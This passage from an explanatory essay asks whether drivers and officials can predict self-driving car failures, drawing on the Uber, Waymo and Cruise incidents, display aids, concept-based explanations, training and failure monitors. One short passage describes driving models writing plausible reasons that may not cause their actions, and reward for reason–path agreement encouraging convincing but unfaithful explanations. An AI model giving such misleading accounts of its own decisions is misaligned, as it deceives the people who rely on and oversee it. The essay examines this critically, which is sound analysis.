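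After that second, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the 1.2-second point, and the brakes had reached that deceleration at once, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph (28 km/h) instead of 39.

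Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

### What the safety driver could have known

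The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB attributes this to automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly when it runs by itself. She had been round the test loop 73 times in automated mode, but her knowledge of the car could not help her while she was looking at her phone.

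An attentive driver could have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and from there she would have had a clear view of the woman in the next lane. The NTSB calculates that she could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds, or about 2 seconds before the impact. (Distance alone would allow her a little longer, if the brakes acted at once.)

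She would have had to decide this by watching the road, because the car gave her no useful sign. The tablet beside her showed the route and the car's movement but not the changing labels, and no alert sounded when the one-second delay began. The car was also slowing by about 1 mph for a right turn at the next junction, which an attentive driver might have mistaken for a response to the woman. If she had waited for the car to brake or sound an alert, she would have reacted too late.

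Uber's instructions could have encouraged her to wait. The company expected safety drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. If the car had usually handled them, 73 laps would have given her good reason to expect it to do so again.

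Each Uber car had a camera facing the driver, so managers could have checked how well safety drivers were watching. They rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 safety drivers who had broken the rule against using a phone. In autumn 2017 Uber also cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars.

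After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also removed the braking delay and changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact.

### A wrong answer in Austin

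Senator Markey (2026) questioned seven companies about their remote assistants. He accepts that the assistants may be an important safeguard, but he found that the companies differ in where they base them, what qualifications they require and how much delay they allow in the connection to the car.

A case in Austin, Texas, shows how an assistant can make things worse. At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

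Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and there was no collision.

The car had been right to stop, but the assistant's answer overrode that. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No", or what the assistant saw and for how long. A flashing light may be dark in a still image or a short clip. Four cars had already driven past, which might have suggested that the bus wasn't loading. The question also had two parts, so an assistant who thought the lights were off and one who thought it was another kind of bus would both answer "No".

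The assistant also has to guess what the car will do with the answer. If "No" is enough to make the car drive on, the assistant should answer "No" only when almost certain. If the software weighs the answer against what the sensors have detected, a best guess may be acceptable. The wording of the question doesn't show which is true.

In an invented example, a car stops 1,000 times when its sensor data indicate a 90 per cent chance of a school bus with active signals. Each time, the car asks a remote assistant whether there is one, and the assistants answer correctly 95 per cent of the time. They wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 stops with such a bus and rightly answer "No" in 95 of the 100 without one. A car that treated every "No" as final would therefore pass an active school bus after 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or 32 per cent.

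If the sensors had put the chance of a bus at only 50 per cent, 5 per cent of the "No" answers would be wrong. The same answer from the same assistant therefore deserves much less trust when the car already has strong evidence of a bus. The software could allow for this by keeping the car stopped, or by asking a second person, whenever an answer contradicts strong evidence. The NTSB has not said how Waymo's software combines the assistant's answer with the sensor evidence.

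Real assistants may be right less often on these questions than on others, since the car's questions are about the scenes that are hardest to judge. They may also make the same errors as the car, because if glare has washed out the bus's lights in the camera image, the assistant sees the same washed-out lights.

A person in the car would have had a better view. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its Austin cars. On a clear morning, a safety driver should easily have seen the lights and the stop arms. Seeing them would not guarantee the right decision, though, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

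Waymo could measure how well its assistants judge such scenes by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their normal work. Outsiders can't estimate how often assistants make mistakes like the one in Austin, because the companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff intervene.

### Passing a bus without asking

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses since September 2025 because of a software fault that could occur without any mistake by a remote assistant. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars to avoid blocking certain vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopping for a school bus was blocking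 the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

Someone watching would have had no reason to expect this. They would naturally assume that a car that stops for a bus has detected it and will wait. But the car could detect the bus and still not wait, because the software had two reasons to respond to a bus, and they called for opposite actions. An engineer who knew the earlier version well could also have failed to predict this, because the feature that keeps cars out of the way of buses was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour before.

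Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. By then the Austin school district had counted 19 violations. The district's lawyer wrote, in a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025), that in one of them the car passed "while the student was still in the road". Five of the 19 came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, since the rollout continued until 17 November.

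The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were going to and from school. In a 24 November email, published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an NHTSA official asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo refused, a district spokesperson told CBS News. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports that the number of improper school bus passes in Austin had reached at least two dozen by late January, including at least four since the update.

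Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and that he was confident they do better than human drivers. He also pointed out that the district had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. He could well be right that the cars do better, but human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison would use the share of each group's encounters that end in a violation.

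On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked. The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA says "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the fix (Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

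Both statements are weaker than they sound. Most incidents could have come after the fix even if it had cut the monthly rate of violations by 70 per cent, because the faulty software was on the road for about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. For example, ten violations a month before the fix and three a month during the nine or so school months after it would give about 20 before and 27 after. Waymo's statement is weaker because an incident does not always lead to a citation. The first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to one.

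NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents. The one on East Oltorf Street happened after the fix. Better software for deciding whether a car is blocking a bus would not have corrected the assistant's answer. The NTSB is investigating another incident, from 25 March 2026 (Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026).

### When the car is wrong but not unsure

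Remote assistants can help only if the car asks them or they notice a problem. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In its recall filing the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. This perception error led the car to pull over, which is sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but dangerous when somebody is under the car. A bystander would expect any driver who had just hit a person to stay still.

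An assistant who could see the scene might also have told the car to stay still, but only if the car had waited for an answer. The car's questions reveal only the cases where its software is uncertain, and in San Francisco the software acted on a mistake.

After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo assistant had more time, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb (NTSB).

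### When every car asks at once

In December 2025 a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power failure caused a surge in these requests, and some cars had to wait for an answer.

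*NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (HeadTopics, 2026) reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars manually and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. These figures need confirmation because the same article misdescribes the question in Austin.

Such a service can quickly become overloaded. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, who take 20 seconds over each request and can therefore answer 60 a minute between them. If each car normally asks for help once every two hours, about seven requests arrive per minute and the assistants are mostly idle. In a power failure, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants can still answer only 60 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every 13 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other eight.

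The streets are blocked even though each car is behaving cautiously and each assistant may be answering correctly. Staff who knew exactly how one car responds to a dark traffic light could still fail to foresee the blockage, because it depends on how many other cars are requesting help at the same time. The company could hire more assistants or let the cars request help less often, though with fewer requests the cars will sometimes drive on when a person would have told them to wait.

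### Police and fire crews

Police officers and firefighters have to predict driverless cars from the street, with no display to check and no driver to make eye contact with. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) described "a clear pattern" of these cars interfering with emergency work. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters, and others had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and told developers to focus on fixing the problem. An officer may not be able to rely on a car even after it has followed her directions. In November 2026 Waymo announced a recall after one of its cars followed an officer's directions at a junction and then was in a collision after something briefly hid the officer (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving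 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). An officer can assume that a human driver who obeys her hand signal will remember her if a van passes between them, but when a driverless car stops, she has to guess whether it stopped for her, for the van or for something else.

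## Does showing what the car sees, or why it acted, help people predict it?

The officer would not have to guess what the car had stopped for if it could show her. Designers can show much more to a supervising driver, because she has a screen. It can display the objects the car has detected, how uncertain the car is, the path it plans to take, or a reason for what it is doing. These aids address the perceptual belief problem directly, because the driver can check whether the car has detected the truck instead of inferring it from the car's behaviour.

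An aid can help her with the stopped truck only if it looks different when the car has missed it.

| Aid | What the driver sees if the car has missed the truck | Why she may not learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | No box around the truck | She has to notice that something is absent, and the car may not use the drawn objects to drive |
| Uncertainty | A high reading, if the network is unsure | The reading stays low if the network is confidently wrong |
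| Planned path | A line that runs on into the truck | The line looks much the same if the car is about to brake |
| Stated reason | A reason that leaves out the truck, such as "lane clear" | It takes time to read and may not be the real reason |

### Boxes around objects and a line along the road

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested two of these aids on silent failures. In a simulator, 48 drivers supervised a car in city traffic through a head-up display, which draws images over the driver's view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around detected objects. A second saw a green line for the car's path over the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its safety margin. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Each group had 12 drivers, half of whom drove by day and half at night.

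Each driver met six hazards that the car failed to handle, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The car gave no warning. The only clue on the display was a missing box, a path that ran through the hazard, or both.

Drivers with boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on a scale where the average rating was 5.2. The planned path had more effect on trust. Compared with no display, it raised trust by 16 points when shown alone and by 21 points with boxes, on a scale where the average rating was 46. Drivers gave these ratings after each failure, so the path raised trust in a car that had just failed to deal with a hazard.

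None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 failures counted in the paper, though 48 drivers with six failures each would make 288. With so few drivers per display, the study could easily have missed a useful benefit. Wang and colleagues calculate that they had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

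Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly. In their statistical model, each display raised drivers' awareness, and drivers with higher awareness took over more often. But drivers rated their awareness after the event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware than someone who has just hit one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. For the path display, the indirect benefit (0.33) and the direct effect (−0.34) also nearly cancel out. For boxes, the indirect benefit was 0.43 and the direct effect was close to zero, so boxes look more promising, though the estimates are imprecise.

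Darkness and hidden hazards mattered much more than the display. The odds of a successful takeover were roughly 15 times lower at night than by day, and nine times higher when the hazard was in view from the start. The paper reports greater driver awareness at night in its discussion, but lower awareness in its results table. Boxes can't help much in advance with a hidden hazard, because the car can't have missed a pedestrian who hasn't stepped out yet.

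Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than those who saw the boxes alone. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two together were too much to take in, but they did not measure workload separately.

The experiment also made the displays easier to use than they would be in a real car. The researchers drew the boxes themselves, so a missing box on a hazard reliably meant that the car had missed it. A real detector's boxes may appear and disappear on objects that the car handles well. Drivers had also practised on a silent failure and then encountered six more in a single session, so they had much more reason to keep checking for missing boxes than an owner whose display has been right for a year.

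### How much a path line can show

A line for the planned path has a further problem at motorway speeds. At 100 km/h, the car travels 139 metres in 5 seconds. If the driver is 139 metres from the stopped truck and the car has detected it, the car will start braking gently after another 10 metres. Five seconds from now it will have covered about 107 metres, so the line on the windscreen will end there. If the car has missed the truck, the line will run the full 139 metres and reach it.

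These two lines look almost identical from the driver's seat. If the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road, the lines' end points appear only about 0.15 degrees apart, less than a third of the width of the full moon. A line that covers only the next 3 seconds is worse, because it doesn't reach the truck until the car is 83 metres away, and she needs about 106 metres to stop.

Designers could make the difference easier to see by changing the colour of the line wherever the car plans to brake. A line is also more useful for spotting steering errors, because drivers can see at a glance that a path leaves the lane on a bend. This may be why results vary between experiments. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen did improve takeovers after silent failures.

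### Showing that the car is near its limits

A display of uncertainty can prompt a driver to pay attention without showing her what the car has missed. It works best where the car can calculate how close it is to a limit. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (*Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, 2023) tested a display of this kind with 40 people aged 39 to 65. The participants drove a simulator in three sessions, using a system that steered and controlled speed but could suspend itself in sharp bends, on roads with erased markings, in traffic jams and in fog.

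One of the limits was the sideways acceleration in a bend, which is *v*²/*r*, where *v* is the speed and *r* the radius of the bend. If a map gives the radius, the car can calculate the acceleration before it gets there. For example, if the system can steer only up to 3 metres per second squared, it can take a bend with a radius of 300 metres at 100 km/h, where the acceleration is 2.6, but not at 110 km/h, where it is 3.1. The display can warn the driver well before the bend.

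In an experiment by Monsaingeon and colleagues, half of the participants had a display of the system's limits, along with sounds and vibrations in the steering wheel, and the others had a basic visual display. The fuller interface improved attention and awareness of which functions were on, and raised trust, though the effects depended on the situation. People also learned more about the system's limits, but this did not necessarily make them drive better when the automation suspended itself. The experiment can't separate the effect of the display of limits from that of the sounds and vibrations.

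Monsaingeon and colleagues cite earlier studies in which drivers took over faster and better anticipated the automation's suspensions when a gradual display, pulsing light or colour change showed that it was becoming unreliable. They also warn that extra visual information can capture attention and increase mental workload, although they expected this to decline with practice.

In all these cases the car can detect that it is reaching a limit, but no similar formula predicts that it is about to miss a truck. If the detector scores the truck at 0.45, just under its threshold, a display could mark that part of the road as doubtful. But the polished tanker that the network classifies as open sky might score 0.001, and the display would then show that the car was confident. Drivers who have learned to watch the road when the display shows high uncertainty may watch the road less when it shows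 low uncertainty. They would then find a confident error harder to catch than if they had no display.

### A planner that has to use named concepts

None of these displays shows why a car has stopped on a road that looks empty. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional, a driverless taxi developer, built a system that does, described in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2026). Their Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) makes the planner base its choice of path on named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and shows those concepts to the driver.

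The starting point was a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It takes a list of objects from the perception system and generates 146 candidate paths. For each path, it calculates a set of numbers, *z*, that summarises the path and the scene together. A final reward layer, *R*, converts *z* into a score for how closely the path resembles what a human driver would do. The planner chooses the path with the highest score.

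CW-Net removes this final layer and puts two new parts in its place. A concept classifier, *C*, converts *z* into one value for each of eight or ten named concepts, depending on the version. A new reward layer, *R*′, then calculates the score from those values alone:

original planner: score = *R*(*z*)

CW-Net: score = *R*′(*C*(*z*))

For example, if the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, *R*′ may give its best score to a path that stops. The dashboard shows the values for the chosen path as percentages.

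Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the two new parts together. Half of the training objective rewarded the classifier for matching the labels on recorded scenes, and the other half rewarded the new reward layer for choosing the same path as the original planner. In simulation, CW-Net drove about as well as the original, with less than 1 per cent difference on every measure.

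They call its explanations "causally faithful" because the planner chooses between paths using only the concept values, which is an advantage over having a separate program suggest reasons afterwards. But *R*′ combines all the values, so the concept with the highest percentage may not be the one that decided the path. Because training also rewards copying the original planner, the exact values may carry information that the concept names don't describe. Experimenters could investigate this by changing one value at a time and checking whether the planner picks a different path.

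The classifier is often wrong about the road. Averaged over the concepts, when it reported a concept, that concept applied only 23 per cent of the time (its precision), and it reported 77 per cent of the cases where a concept did apply (its recall). It recognised slow driving well and cyclists hardly at all. Kenny and colleagues argue that concepts with low accuracy are often the most useful, because they reveal what the planner has failed to learn. This makes sense for an engineer looking for faults, but a driver has to remember that "approaching stopped vehicle" describes how the planner has classified the scene, and that there may be no vehicle there.

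### Three surprises on a test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and took it to a private track with a safety driver. Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of Kenny's co-authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that Motional used an earlier, experimental planner with "notable gaps". The surprises arose unplanned during ordinary testing.

The car repeatedly stopped shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out. The driver thought the zone was the cause, but the display gave a high value for "close to another vehicle", which the researchers had defined as within 3 metres. When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the value fell and the car set off again. This supports the explanation that the parked vehicles caused the stops, though moving the car also changed its position relative to everything else. In this case the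 researchers used a simpler version of CW-Net, in which the classifier runs alongside the original reward layer. The planner therefore did not use the concepts to choose its path, so the claim of causal faithfulness does not apply.

Elsewhere on the track, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked just before each stop, although no vehicle was there. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with a similar pattern of speeds and concept values. Someone who blamed the cone would have wrongly predicted that the car would now drive on. The explanation allowed a better prediction, but only for this spot, because it did not show what made the planner react as if a vehicle were there or where else it would do so.

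In the third surprise, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time, yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver gradually noticed this and began switching on the automation at lower speeds. The researchers later found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had set up the planner to use information about cyclists. The planner had been choosing paths that would have hit the cyclist, and an emergency backup had stopped the car each time.

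The driver's extra caution was justified, even though the original prediction that the car would stop was correct. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* suggests that a driver who knows about such a fault could slow down or take over sooner. The dashboard also had a map of detected objects. A driver relying on it could have seen the cyclist there and wrongly concluded that the planner was taking the cyclist into account.

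### What CW-Net could show about a missed truck

CW-Net explains the planner, not the perception system that supplies it. If the perception system fails to detect our stopped truck, the planner gets no information about it, and the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" will probably stay low. The value could stay just as low if the perception system detected the truck and the planner ignored it. The driver could learn from a low value that something might be wrong, but not which step had failed.

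But the car will often brake even when the value stays low. Suppose the value rises for 77 per cent of the stopped vehicles the car will brake for, and for none that it will miss. If the car misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, the value will stay low for about 231 of the 1,000, and the car will brake for 230 of those. A driver who took over whenever the value stayed low would prevent the one collision, but she would take over for almost one in four stopped vehicles.

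CW-Net may be better at warning of phantom braking. On the test drives, the car tended to slow down when the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50 per cent, so a driver who saw a high value on a road that looked empty could prepare for the car to brake. She would still have to rule out a real obstacle she couldn't see, such as the dark roll of carpet beyond her headlights.

### Did the explanations improve prediction?

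People can reject a wrong explanation without being able to predict what the car will do. For example, someone might no longer think the cone explains the car's behavior but still not know whether the car will stop once the cone is gone.

In an online study by Kenny and colleagues, nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public watched recordings from the test track. They chose between two reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and rated their confidence. They then watched the same recordings with CW-Net's explanations and answered again.

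Beliefs about the reason improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others. A belief counted as improved if the person switched to the right answer, became more confident in a right answer, or became less confident in a wrong one. People whose beliefs improved also tended to make better predictions, which were again scored partly on confidence. However, everyone answered first without the explanations and then with them, so some people may have changed their answers because they had more time to think, or because they guessed that the new information was supposed to change their minds.

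A larger study avoided this problem by giving different people different information. A human drove the car through Las Vegas for several hours while the planner and CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers recruited 100 people online to watch recordings of the drives. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the analysis covered 99 of them after attention checks. One group saw CW-Net's explanations, and the other saw the car's speed and steering. The researchers paused each recording and asked participants what information the planner was using, why it was behaving as it was, and what it would do if something changed.

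For surprising events, the explanations helped with all three. The table converts the reported effect sizes into the chance that a random person given explanations would outscore one from the other group, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Question | Effect size (*d*) | Chance of outscoring someone without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| What information is it using? | 1.29 | 82% |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | 76% |
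| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | 67% |

A chance of 50 per cent would mean the explanations made no difference. The questions about information and reasons are close to what CW-Net displays, so people could probably read some of the answers off the screen. Prediction is the harder test, and it showed the smallest benefit, with a margin of error from about 56 to 76 per cent. For unsurprising events, the explanations had no significant effect on any of the three kinds of question.

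This is good evidence that people can use the concepts to predict how a planner would respond to a change in the scene. It is weaker evidence that a driver could do so on a motorway. The participants answered while the recording was frozen, and nobody had to take over. The researchers had also selected surprising events in advance, whereas a driver doesn't know which stopped vehicle will matter. According to The Rundown, the researchers describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept and note that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages.

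### Reasons that a driving model writes itself

CW-Net can only give reasons from its list of eight or ten concepts, and training it requires labelled examples of each. Some newer driving models write their reasons in ordinary language, so they can describe any scene. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, for example, writes a short account of what matters in the scene before producing a path. If it had missed the stopped truck, it might write that the lane was clear, and the driver could see at once that this was wrong.

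A written reason can match what the car does without being the cause. If a model writes "slowing for a stopped vehicle" as the car slows, it may have reacted to a shadow and written the sentence that usually went with slowing in its training data. Tomov argues that explanations in natural language may be understandable without being accurate. Tomov develops a competing method and so has an interest in saying this, but the concern is reasonable.

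NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 partly by rewarding it when its written reasons and its paths agreed. This should help with prediction over the next few seconds, because a driver who reads that the car is about to stop for a truck can expect it to stop. It helps her less in predicting what the car will do at the next truck, because that depends on what actually caused the first stop. Training for agreement could even make wrong reasons more convincing, since the model can also earn the reward by writing a plausible reason for a path it would have chosen anyway.

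Tests of other models show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it will do or what it has encoded. On the cone course, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly described its mistake and then left the course at the same place again. One of the small vision-language models often named the wrong indicator although its final layer encoded the right one. Neither result comes from a production driving system.

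Researchers can test whether a written reason affects the path by replacing "lane clear" with "stopped truck ahead" before the model calculates its path. If the path stays the same, the model was not using the sentence. They can also remove the object that the model names from the scene, much as Kenny and colleagues removed the cone, and see whether the car still stops. A high score for agreement between reasons and paths cannot replace these tests, because the two could agree every time even if the model never used its reasons to choose a path.

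Even an accurate reason may come too late for the driver to use. At 240 words a minute, a ten-word sentence takes 2.5 seconds to read, and at 100 km/h the car covers 69 metres in that time. In the first motorway example, the driver had 0.8 seconds to notice that the car was not slowing down.

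## Can training, warnings or limits on use replace prediction?

Training, warnings and limits on use can't replace prediction, because each still requires a person or software to predict where or when the car will fail. But they could help the driver earlier, so that she wouldn't have to work anything out in those 0.8 seconds. A course could teach her where the car tends to fail, a warning could alert her that it is about to fail, and a limit on use could keep it away from places where it would fail.

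### Teaching drivers where the car fails

Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, tested whether a course teaches drivers more than a manual. They gave 96 British drivers a nine-page manual for an imaginary automated car. Half also took an online course, in which they watched 20 short clips of real roads, judged whether it would be safe to switch on the automation in each, and then got an explanation of the right answer. Before and after training, both groups took a similar test with new clips and no explanations.

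Reading the manual raised one group's average score from 11.1 to 13.9 out of 20, while reading it and taking the course raised another group's from 9.8 to 17.8. Before training, 46 of the 48 drivers in each group thought it was safe to use the automation on a road with poor lane markings. Afterwards, 39 of those who had taken the course gave the markings as a reason not to use it, compared with 24 of those who had only read the manual.

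However, the right answer was "no" for 17 of the 20 clips in each test. A driver who had learned only to say "no" every time would have scored 17, so we can't tell from the score alone whether drivers knew the answers or were just being cautious. The drivers also took the second test only five minutes after the training.

In *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, Merriman, Revell and Plant also tested drivers' decisions in a simulator. Of 45 drivers, 15 heard only a short description of the system, 15 read the manual, and 15 took the course and learned a mnemonic for the steps to switch the system on. On each of five motorway drives, the car offered to take over and the driver had two minutes to accept or refuse. The table shows how many of the 15 drivers in each group decided correctly.

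| Motorway drive | Right decision | Description only | Manual | Course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions, country | accept | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Good conditions, busier | accept | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | refuse | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Debris | refuse | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Glare | refuse | 3 | 14 | 13 |

Drivers who took the course accepted in good conditions as often as the untrained group, so the course did not simply make them refuse everything. The manual and the course improved decisions about equally, although drivers found the decisions less mentally demanding after the course. Most of the improvement came from the glare drive, which accounted for 11 of the 15 extra correct refusals in the manual group and 10 of the 14 in the course group.

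Some drivers who accepted in glare reasoned, "if I can see, so can the automation", while others thought the sensors would see better than they could. Training largely corrected both beliefs. It helped much less with potholes, which most of the trained drivers who accepted did not mention, perhaps because they didn't notice them or didn't think they mattered. In the debris drive, most of those who wrongly accepted had seen the first obstacle but assumed the road was clear after they passed it.

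Both studies scored drivers against a list of conditions that the researchers had written for a fictional car. They show that people can learn such a list, but they didn't test how well one predicts a real network's errors. The researchers also made sure that people saw the manual. In an older survey that Merriman and colleagues cite, 150 of 365 drivers had not read theirs.

In a different kind of test, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving in a city (*Should I take over?*, 2019). Participants had to press a button whenever they felt the car could no longer cope. One group first received specific information about the system's functions and limits, and the other received none. The informed group was apparently no better at deciding when to take over.

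With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The tasks also differed. Glare lasts for minutes, so a driver who knows it is on the list can recognise it and leave the automation off, whereas our driver in a city has to judge one situation after another as each develops.

### Why the list is never complete

A manual can list conditions in which failures are common, such as glare or faded markings, but not the individual objects that a learned detector will miss, because nobody has a rule that picks them out. The maker could add "stopped trucks" to the list, but the car detects nearly all of them, so the entry wouldn't help the driver predict whether the car will miss the one ahead.

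The list in the Merriman studies includes obstacles on the road, but a driver can follow that advice only after she spots the obstacle. By then she is already approaching it with the automation on and needs to know whether the car has detected it too.

A course could leave out the list and teach only that drivers are responsible for everything the car does. They would then brake whenever they would in an ordinary car, without trying to predict what the automated one will do. This advice is sound, but it is hard to follow when the car nearly always brakes just after the driver would have. The drivers on the Swedish test track had received both kinds of instruction, yet 28 per cent still hit the object.

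Practice might prepare drivers better than either kind of instruction. Miller (2022) proposed an experiment on simulator practice in *Simulated Extreme Experiential Training for Engaging Automation*, but reported no results. Drivers would experience rare and extreme scenes, including missed objects, false alarms, and hazards that the car detects but the driver can't see. After about a month, they would return for a test with both familiar and new scenes. The new scenes would show whether they had learned anything general about the car or only the cases they had practised.

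### A second network that predicts failures

If drivers can't learn where a network will fail, another network might. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) describes an early version of this idea. The researchers divided about 150,000 recordings of human driving in Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained a network on the first part to choose a speed and steering angle from video. They then ran it on the second part and marked a failure wherever its choice differed from the human driver's by more than a set amount, such as 10 degrees at the steering wheel or 5 km/h.

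A second network learned from those marked recordings to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. The researchers tested both networks on the third part. They kept the parts separate because testing a network on recordings it had learned from would have understated its errors on new ones.

A warning two seconds before the car was due to brake would reach our driver when she was 185 metres from the stopped truck. She needs about 106 metres to react and stop, so she would have 2.8 seconds to spare.

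Hecker and colleagues calculated what would happen if a human took over in the scenes with the highest predicted risk. With a human driving a quarter of the time, they report a safety gain of 154 per cent over a system that hands over at regular intervals. They don't define this gain. If it compares the failures that remain, handovers based on predicted risk prevented about 70 per cent of failures and regular handovers 25 per cent. With a stricter definition of failure (5 degrees or 2 km/h), handovers based on predicted risk prevented only about 37 per cent.

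These failures were departures from what a human did, and many were probably harmless. The driving network failed most often at intersections, partly because it had no information about the driver's route. If the driver turned right and the network steered straight on, that counted as a failure, so the second network could do well partly by recognising intersections. The second network could learn only from failures in its recordings. If the recordings included no failure involving a tanker polished enough to reflect the sky, it might be no better prepared for one than the driving network.

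### Detecting unfamiliar scenes and inconsistent answers

Some monitors look for unfamiliar input instead of predicting failure. A simple version records the average μ and the usual spread σ of each of the network's features over the training images. For a new image with features *f*, it calculates

unfamiliarity = Σ [(*f* − μ) / σ]²

The sum runs over all the features. With 300 features, ordinary training images score about 300 on average, and the monitor raises an alert when an image scores far above that. The monitor could catch some of the detector's high-confidence errors. If the polished tanker produced the features of open sky at twice their usual strength, the detector would report no truck with high confidence, but the monitor could still flag the image. If the reflection produced ordinary sky features, the score would stay near 300 and the monitor would not flag it.

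The car also won't necessarily get an unfamiliar scene wrong. Its detector may recognize a truck with a strange advertisement on its side, yet miss a plain white truck of a kind that appears thousands of times in the training data.

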